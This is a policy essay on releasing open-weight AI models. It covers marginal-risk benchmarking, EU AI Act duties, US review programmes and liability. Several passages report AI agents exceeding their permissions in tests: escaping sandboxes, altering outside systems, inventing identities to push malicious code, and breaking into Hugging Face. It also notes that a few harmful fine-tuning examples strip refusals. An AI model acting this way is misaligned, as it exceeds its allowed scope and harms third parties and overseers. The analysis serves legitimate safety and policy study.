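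Developers can also learn from comparing two models' scores even when the scores mean little on their own. Nobody knows what score on a biology quiz makes a model dangerous, and tricks such as picking the longest answer can inflate the score. But if both models benefit equally from a trick, subtracting one score from the other removes its effect.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of comparison, as Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench illustrate. This benchmark gives partial credit for each step towards a working exploit and averages the scores over 41 tasks.

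| Model | Availability | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Weights released June 2026 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Weights released July 2026 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights released August 2026 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 was 22 points above Kimi K3 and 22 below GPT-5.6 Sol, so it looks like a large increase in risk compared with other open-weight models but well behind the frontier compared with closed ones. The figures for the open-weight models are at least plausible, since CAISI also measured Kimi K3 at 32% and found it better than GLM-5.2.

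Tse and colleagues tie scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier. Releases well below it need only light measures, while those that exceed it need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. GLM-5.3 could qualify for either treatment, because it trails on ExploitBench but narrowly beat both closed models on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, with a score of 84.5.

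For most attackers, other downloadable models are a better comparison than closed ones. A closed model's score overstates what attackers can get from it, because the provider can refuse requests and close accounts. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests. An intelligence agency with its own hacking tools might gain little from GLM-5.3, whereas a small gang might gain a great deal.

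Benchmark scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3, so it would have widened access to hacking skills even if the two had scored the same. However, KIberblick calls its hardware requirement brutal and puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of the model, which lower that requirement.

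It is also hard to know how capable the existing models are. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. Someone with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power could presumably have produced something similar from the weights published in June. GLM-5.3 added little for such a person, although few attackers have those resources.

This also casts doubt on short fine-tuning studies. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles and saw almost no improvement, and it took this as a sign that the model was already close to its limit. Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of training tasks and more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score. The two models differ in many ways, so the contrast does not prove that OpenAI missed something. But a developer who fails to improve a model in a few weeks learns only a limited amount about what a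 well-funded team could do with it in several months.

### How small increases add up

A rule could allow developers to publish any model that scores at most 8 points above the best one already available for download. Kimi K3 would have passed, because it scored 7.8 points more than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 would have failed, because the best score was then 32.2 and the limit would have been 40.2. But three further models, each scoring 8 points more than the last, could have raised the best score from 32.2 to 56.2 without breaking the rule, leaving the public with a more capable model than GLM-5.3.

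If the best available score is c and each release may raise it by up to d, then n releases can raise it to c + nd, so the rule sets no upper limit. That score also cannot fall, because nobody can recall published weights.

Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically. One way to do so would be to compare each release with a model from a fixed date. By that measure, GLM-5.3 is a 30-point increase over GLM-5.2 in just over ten weeks. Another way would be to set a fixed ceiling, like OpenAI's High level, that applies regardless of how capable competing models become. Outsiders could enforce such a ceiling only if they knew what it was.

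Supporters of open release reasonably reply that a limit does little if one company observes it and others ignore it. A company that withholds a model no better than its rivals' loses users and influence without making anyone safer. This argument is strong when the rival models are already available. It is much weaker when a developer only expects someone else to publish soon, because every developer can say that about the others.

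They also argue that defences improve between releases. If security teams use each new model to find and fix flaws, a 30-point gain on a benchmark need not bring a matching rise in successful attacks. They say several small increases in capability also give those teams more time to adjust than one large increase. Z.ai can point to some results. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company has documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. According to Axios, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help.

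Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it also publishes weights, so he is not simply opposed to the practice. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them.

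Some early fears proved exaggerated. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. But this result was reassuring only briefly, because about a month later Z.ai released a model with a much higher overall score on the same benchmark.

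The reply is most convincing for software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. It is less convincing for biology, because a better model does not by itself produce a vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment. In both fields, the reply depends on defences improving at least as fast as the models, and Thinking Machines still lists how to measure the readiness of those defences among its unanswered questions.

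## Laws written for developers who control deployment

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai each decided what to test and which results would be too dangerous. European Union law now determines some of those choices. Critics have opposite complaints about how it treats open weights.

Some developers complain that regulators expect things they cannot do once a model's weights are public, such as monitoring its use or recalling it. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law it was meant to implement. Two years earlier, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other supporters of open development had asked EU legislators for proportionate requirements that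 took account of how open models are built.

The other complaint is that the law demands too little of open releases, even though nobody can undo them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for a Brussels think tank, points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety.

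Each complaint is right about part of the law. A developer can meet most of the safety duties after publishing a model's weights, though recall is the clearest exception. But the duties cover only the largest models and rarely apply to people who modify them.

### Which open-weight models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

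| Type of model | Duties |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Technical documentation for the authorities, documentation for downstream developers, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and an EU representative if the developer is based elsewhere |
| General-purpose, with a free and open-source licence | Only the copyright policy and the summary of the training data |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties of a general-purpose model, plus notifying the Commission, evaluation with adversarial testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity |

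These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

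The EU has since amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which was published in its Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

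Foreign developers have the same duties. A Chinese lab that uploads a model for download in the EU is its "provider", the Act's term for whoever is legally responsible for it. The lab can avoid this responsibility by clearly excluding the EU market, in which case a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the provider.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. A developer loses the exemption if it requires separate commercial licences for particular uses, or makes companies with many users get extra permission. Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because Moonshot requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement. GLM-5.3 is harder to judge, because Z.ai requires a security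 review only for very large companies that want to sell access to the model, and the guidelines allow proportionate safety conditions.

An exempt developer does not have to keep records of its tests for the authorities or write documentation for companies that build on its model. Yet poor documentation was one of the two biggest problems that downstream developers reported in Gao and colleagues' survey. The exempt developer must still publish basic information about what the model can do and where it falls short, which downstream developers can use.

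The 10²⁵ cut-off also misses some capable models. DeepSeek's R1 was only about four months behind the closed frontier when it came out, and the company reported no safety evaluation. R1 is based on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of these two numbers:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

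V3's training compute was a third of the cut-off. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 also counts, but it would have had to triple the total to reach the cut-off. The duty to evaluate would therefore not apply to a model like R1 unless the Commission designated it.

The cut-off may also soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. A developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view these reduce a systemic risk without removing the need to manage it.

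### Complying after the weights are public

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's chapter on these models. Amazon, Google, IBM, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which all publish some weights, are among the signatories listed on the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not listed. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

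| Duty | Can a developer comply once the weights are public? |
|---|---|
| Document the model | Yes |
| Evaluate the model | Yes, and so can anyone else |
| Make safeguards withstand attack | The developer can test them beforehand, but cannot repair copies that others hold |
| Monitor the model after release | Partly |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, if it hears about them |
| Withdraw or recall the model | It can stop its own downloads, but cannot recall copies |
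| Protect the weights from theft | The duty ends on publication |

Documentation is the easiest duty. Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on the model, its test results and the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must revise the report if those reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must also revise the report every six months unless nothing relevant has changed. A material change in the model's capabilities, for example through further training, is one reason for a revision. The Code does not specify whether this includes training by third parties. If it does, a developer might have to revise its report because someone else's fine-tuning had materially improved the model's capabilities.

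The evaluation requirements suit open-weight models better than the first complaint implies. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks after testers have drawn out everything it can do. Safeguards must also be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer that plans to publish weights can hardly meet this standard without a tampering evaluation, which most developers apparently skipped in 2025.

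Passing the tests is harder than running them. None of the seven safeguards that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood every attack while preserving the model's abilities. A developer may therefore have to show that the risk is acceptable even with the refusals removed, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The Code also suggests withholding the weights at first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

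Open developers have an advantage in adversarial testing by outsiders. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights counts as one way to do this, whereas the developer of a closed model has to arrange special access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers of closed models often can only send prompts and read the answers, and that two organisations had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They add that the Code requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. But if outsiders first get access to an open-weight model on release day, their findings come too late to influence the decision to publish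 it.

The Code's **monitoring** requirements are fairly modest, although monitoring is often cited as impossible. Nine of the Code's 11 example methods do not require the developer to see anyone's requests. These include bug bounties, user feedback, incident report forms, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of the model. The other two are logging the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring features of closed models that users cannot see, such as hidden reasoning. A developer must also monitor its own products that use the model, such as Moonshot's app and API, though it cannot see how private copies are used.

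**Incident reporting** has the same weakness. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If someone uses a downloaded copy of a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer reads about it in a newspaper three months later, it then has days to report what it knows. That may be little more than what was in the article. A later report should explain the cause, including the prompts the attacker used and how the safeguards failed, but the attacker may be the only one who has that information. Since the Code requires information only "to the best of their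 knowledge", the developer could comply with a nearly empty report.

The **recall** duty fits the first complaint best. If a model's risks become unacceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", and the Commission can also request a recall. Once the weights are public, a developer can only delete its download page, ask Hugging Face to remove copies, and tighten the licence for new versions. Licences are a weak tool, though. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade this.

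The Code provides no substitute for recalling a model. It requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing later, so a developer of open weights should set a wider margin before release. This is reasonable, and it means some models would be acceptable through an API but not as downloads.

The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also does not apply to a closed model less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. One very capable open release could therefore exempt several other companies from this part of the Code.

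Some campaigners worry more about whether anyone checks compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. Open weights make test results easier to verify, because anyone with enough hardware can repeat a developer's tests on the published model. But nobody can tell from the weights how much computing power was used to train them.

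### A small lab that fine-tunes a large model

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

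Suppose a five-person company in Lisbon fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens to answer medical questions in Portuguese. Meta trained the original model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it in the systemic-risk category.

- Threshold for becoming the provider: 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- The company's fine-tuning: 6 × 405 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The company uses about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold compute and would need more than five trillion tokens to cross the threshold. If it could not find or estimate Meta's figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would still be far below it.

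The name under which a company releases a modified model might matter more than the compute used to modify it. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), infers that the original provider remains responsible for a modification below the one-third compute threshold unless the modifier puts the result on the market under its own name or trademark. Many people who upload fine-tuned models do this. According to the Commission's FAQ, however, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the threshold. Neither reading is final, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

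A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too. The five people in Lisbon would then have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it against attack and track incidents. This could be expensive, and they may not have anyone who knows how to do it.

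Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification increases danger. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment, 51 harmful examples were enough to undo most of the same Llama model's refusals. If training involved a million tokens in total, it took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one five-millionth of the threshold. Someone could remove the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publish the result while staying far below it. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly affected systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. It would then have to find the person responsible, who may have uploaded the model anonymously from outside the EU.

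Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warned that modifications like this could make rules for the original developers ineffective. They considered three remedies:

- Regulators could put duties directly on people who modify models. This targets those who create the new risk, but there are a great many of them, and some know too little about the original model to test it properly.
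- The original developers could have to guard against dangerous modifications. They are fewer and richer, but cannot foresee every change.
- Governments could issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies. This burdens developers least and may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, some duties for original developers, and targeted rules for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The duties for original developers are much less effective with open weights, because the original developer cannot refuse a suspicious fine-tuning dataset.

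The Lisbon company has separate duties if it turns its model into a product. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that requirements to mark AI-generated content and a ban on systems for making sexual deepfakes both apply from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images. It is unclear whether a filter that users can delete would count as a reasonable measure. Because the ban applies to AI systems, it is also unclear how it affects someone who publishes only the weights of an image model.

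Products in a high-risk category face further duties from December 2027 or August 2028. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on who is responsible for what along the supply chain and which modifications trigger new duties.

### California, New York and China

California lawmakers have already responded to the first complaint. An early version of the state's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, including copies. Critics said this would make it impossible to publish weights, and legislators limited the requirement to models under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

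Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and relies mostly on disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's cut-off, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law has no exemption for open weights, but developers can meet most of its requirements after publishing them. Its provision on protecting weights covers only unreleased ones. The Lisbon company's fine-tuning would use far too little computing power to bring it under the law.

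New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Under amendments agreed at the time, its duties begin on 1 January 2027 and developers have 72 hours to report an incident. In both states, as in Europe, a developer of open weights may not know that an incident involved its model.

China's binding rules for generative AI services date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the rules covered both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than dangerous capabilities. Recent Chinese advice addresses open models more directly. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, wants developers and open-source communities to work together on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying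 security obligations. Developers can do all of this after giving up control of the weights, but the effect depends on whether the people who download the model cooperate.

### Who is liable when a modified model does harm

A developer can comply with all these rules and still face a lawsuit, and the law on who should pay is unsettled. In the EU, the answer will depend largely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

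Suppose a clinic buys the Lisbon company's medical chatbot, the chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a patient suffers kidney damage. The patient could probably sue the company as the manufacturer of the chatbot. The company might reply that the error was already in Llama. Meta could answer that the error came from the fine-tuning. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. To find the source of the error, someone would have to run both models on the same questions, which is at least possible when the weights are public.

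The result changes if the company gives its model away. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads the same model would usually be exempt. A business that builds the hobbyist's model into a product takes on the liability, so it has a strong reason to test a model that came with no documentation.

Deliberate misuse is much harder for liability law to address. An attacker who strips a model's safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital is liable, but the victims may never find the attacker, who may also have no money. Patients could try to sue the developer instead. They would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because strangers can remove its safeguards, which is true of nearly every open-weight model. The developer would argue that the attacker's intervening crime relieved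 it of responsibility. The patients would answer that the developer knew how easily people remove refusals, and that a tampering evaluation would have shown what the model could do without them. A developer that had run such an evaluation and released the model anyway would have given the patients evidence for their case, so liability law could discourage the testing that the Code requires.

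## Government testing programmes and open-weight models

Developers cannot write or download some of the tests they need before publishing a model's weights, partly because a public set of realistic dangerous requests could help attackers. A security agency can write such a set and keep it secret. Agencies also employ people who know how real attackers work, while many developers have no safety specialist. An agency can also judge the results without a commercial interest in the release.

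Testing hacking agents safely also takes skill, and even specialists get it wrong. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), AISI disclosed on 4 August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. Those models were closed, but an open-weight agent could escape the same way, and a five-person company would probably be worse than AISI at containing it.

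### The American voluntary review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced models. It has three steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability.
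2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order rules out a mandatory licence. Its benchmarks cover only hacking, so they would not help a developer worried about biological weapons. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which means a developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning why.

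The order does not mention open weights. The exclusion of open-weight models emerged on 4 August, when officials presented the finished framework to companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

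*Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) cited two anonymous sources for the exclusion of open-weight models from safety testing, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three. Some of these sources may have spoken to more than one outlet. The accounts agree, but the White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders cannot check its wording.

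The exclusion is odd because the procedure would suit an open-weight release rather well. The procedure is a staged release much like Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, except that it starts with a government test that a developer could not run itself.

The administration soon seemed to reconsider. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials had told companies at the 4 August meeting that they might add open-weight models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. But in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

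If officials define "frontier-level" by comparison with the best closed model at the time, open-weight models that stay a few months behind may never qualify, however capable they become. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, but newer closed models had overtaken both by August. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, and the order allows one.

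Secrecy makes matters worse for small developers, who would not know how to prepare for a future review. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its previews, but it included some large publishers of weights. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among the companies that met officials.

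### The case for leaving open weights out

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models and sells the chips that run them. In late July, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before officials presented the framework.

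The timing suggests that the campaign had some influence. However, MacCarthy says it targeted export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models. That is different from asking for an exemption from testing, and there is little public evidence that either group asked for one.

The White House had not explained the exclusion when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* appeared that week. The closest thing to an official defence came from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, at a security conference on the day of the meeting. He said the administration wanted to "build U.S. open source, make it competitive" and have the whole world prefer it. He also said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. But he was talking about regulation in general. A voluntary test with a classified benchmark that agencies can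 update is much closer to the "flexible, adaptable structure" he said he wanted instead.

A better argument is that if only American developers waited 30 days, they would lose a month to Chinese rivals, who released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in three successive months. The review depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and Chinese labs have little reason to care about that. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones.

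The delay is a drawback, but it justifies a quick review rather than no review. A developer that could not spare 30 days could decline if the programme is as voluntary as the order provides. MacCarthy doubts that it is, because any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls.

Another possible reason, Tech Brew suggested, is that anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless". This is true of a review that counts refusals, but the order calls for tests of what a model can do, and those results still apply after someone removes the refusals. They matter more for an open-weight model because its developer can't stop misuse by closing accounts.

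### MacCarthy's case for including them

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaigners that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. He argues that open models should still go through the same risk assessment as closed ones, because publishing weights is a business decision and does not make a model's ordinary use safer.

MacCarthy's best example comes from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion as reported, that plan would exempt the newer model from a review that the older one might have needed. That would be hard to justify, since a fault would be harder to fix in the open model. Open-weight models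 can also misbehave in tests. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

He is less convincing on removable safeguards. He correctly replies that people can also remove them from closed models, by fine-tuning or by distillation (training a new model on the closed model's answers). But the company that runs a closed model has a chance to catch and stop them.

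MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail the review, and to enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares this with gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison works best for the largest models. Few people can run Kimi K3 without renting machines, so pressure on cloud companies would reach many users. Smaller models would be harder to control, and a file shared once can reappear on servers abroad. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities are the real difficulty and hopes that cooperation with China will deal with them.

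A company would also be more guarded about showing an unfinished model to an agency that could forbid its release than to one that only offers advice. Congress would probably have to grant the power to ban models, because Trump's order expressly does not authorise mandatory preclearance.

In a piece on American open-weight models published in September, Hedlin proposes that the government set performance and safety criteria for frontier open-weight models and promise to pay American labs that meet them, rather than threaten developers. He thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. If the safety criteria measured more than refusals, labs would have a reason to pass a demanding test and money to prepare for it.

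### Testing after release

Governments can test a model without the developer's cooperation once its weights are public. CAISI and AISI have tested several Chinese models this way, so the Reuters headline could mislead readers into thinking that the US government never tests open weights.

| Model | Weights released | Government results published | Main finding on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | July 2026, by AISI and CAISI separately | About level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks |
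| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 2026, by both institutes together | Well behind the best American models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 8 December 2026, by AISI | About level with Claude Mythos 5 on three better-defended networks |

The joint assessment tested Kimi K3 on a long simulated network attack and on individual exploits from ExploitBench. Kimi K3 trailed clearly on both, and the results support each other because the tests cover different skills.

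One advantage of this approach is independence from the developer. Testers can publish an unflattering result without the developer's approval, which METR needed for its account of gpt-oss. They can also run the model on their own machines, whereas testing through an API sends every question through the developer's servers, so an agency that wants to use secret material has to trust the company. An agency would have good reason not to send classified questions to Moonshot, but it can put them to a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

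The main drawback is timing. AISI published its findings on Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after Moonshot released the weights, too late to affect the release. Defenders could still use the results to set priorities, and Moonshot could use them for its next model. Shared testing before release would have required either that Moonshot let a foreign government examine the model or that a Chinese body do the same work.

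These results are also not worst-case estimates. AISI made no special effort to draw out GLM-5.2's abilities, whereas OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss included training it to hack. A well-funded attacker might therefore get more out of GLM-5.2 than the published comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests. A developer whose training system is still running can find the worst case more easily than an outside institute that has only just downloaded a very large model's weights.

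The US government tests Chinese open-weight models after their release, but if the reports of the exclusion are right, its new programme offers American developers of such models no testing before release. Some of these developers may be able to get testing through separate agreements. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google DeepMind publishes the weights of some of its models. A start-up without such an agreement has fewer alternatives.

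### What industry offers instead

On 27 July, a week before the White House meeting, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM, Dell and other companies. The alliance aims to build open defensive AI tools, according to Sweezy (2026) in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join.

Such defensive tools are in demand. Hugging Face needed a Chinese model to investigate its July break-in, which an OpenAI model had carried out during a test. Better tools could also help society withstand attacks that open-weight models make easier. But the alliance's stated aim does not include testing members' models before release and telling them whether to publish, so the alliance is not a substitute for a government review.

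Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including the permissions an agent receives and the isolated environment it runs in. This is good advice for a company deploying an agent, but it does not help a developer decide whether to release weights, because an attacker will build a different system around them.

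Private testers, such as the four organisations that examined Inkling, can partly substitute for government testing. They can provide expertise and a second opinion, but the developer chooses them, and they lack the classified material that makes government testing valuable.

Lobbying is still mostly about access to open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve that access, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). No comparable campaign supports developers who want the government to test their models before release.

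## Whether developers lack the means or the will

Few developers of open-weight models publish tests of what an attacker could do with a modified copy. They may lack the money, hardware and specialists for such tests, or they may have these resources but no pressure from customers, regulators or competitors to run them. Grants would help developers that lack the resources but would do little for those that see no reason to test.

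### What developers have published

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) to cover those risks. Only one family fulfilled all four, and most, meaning at least 19 of the 37, fulfilled none.

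The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the review on 4 May 2026, after all 37 model families had been released. No developer had agreed to its criteria, so a low score does not show that anyone broke a promise. But the idea of testing a tampered model was already public. FAR.AI released its free Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025, and OpenAI published its attack on gpt-oss a month later.

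Casper and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier. They chose the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a foundation model that year. They then read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model and noted how much space it gave to five kinds of safety measure. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

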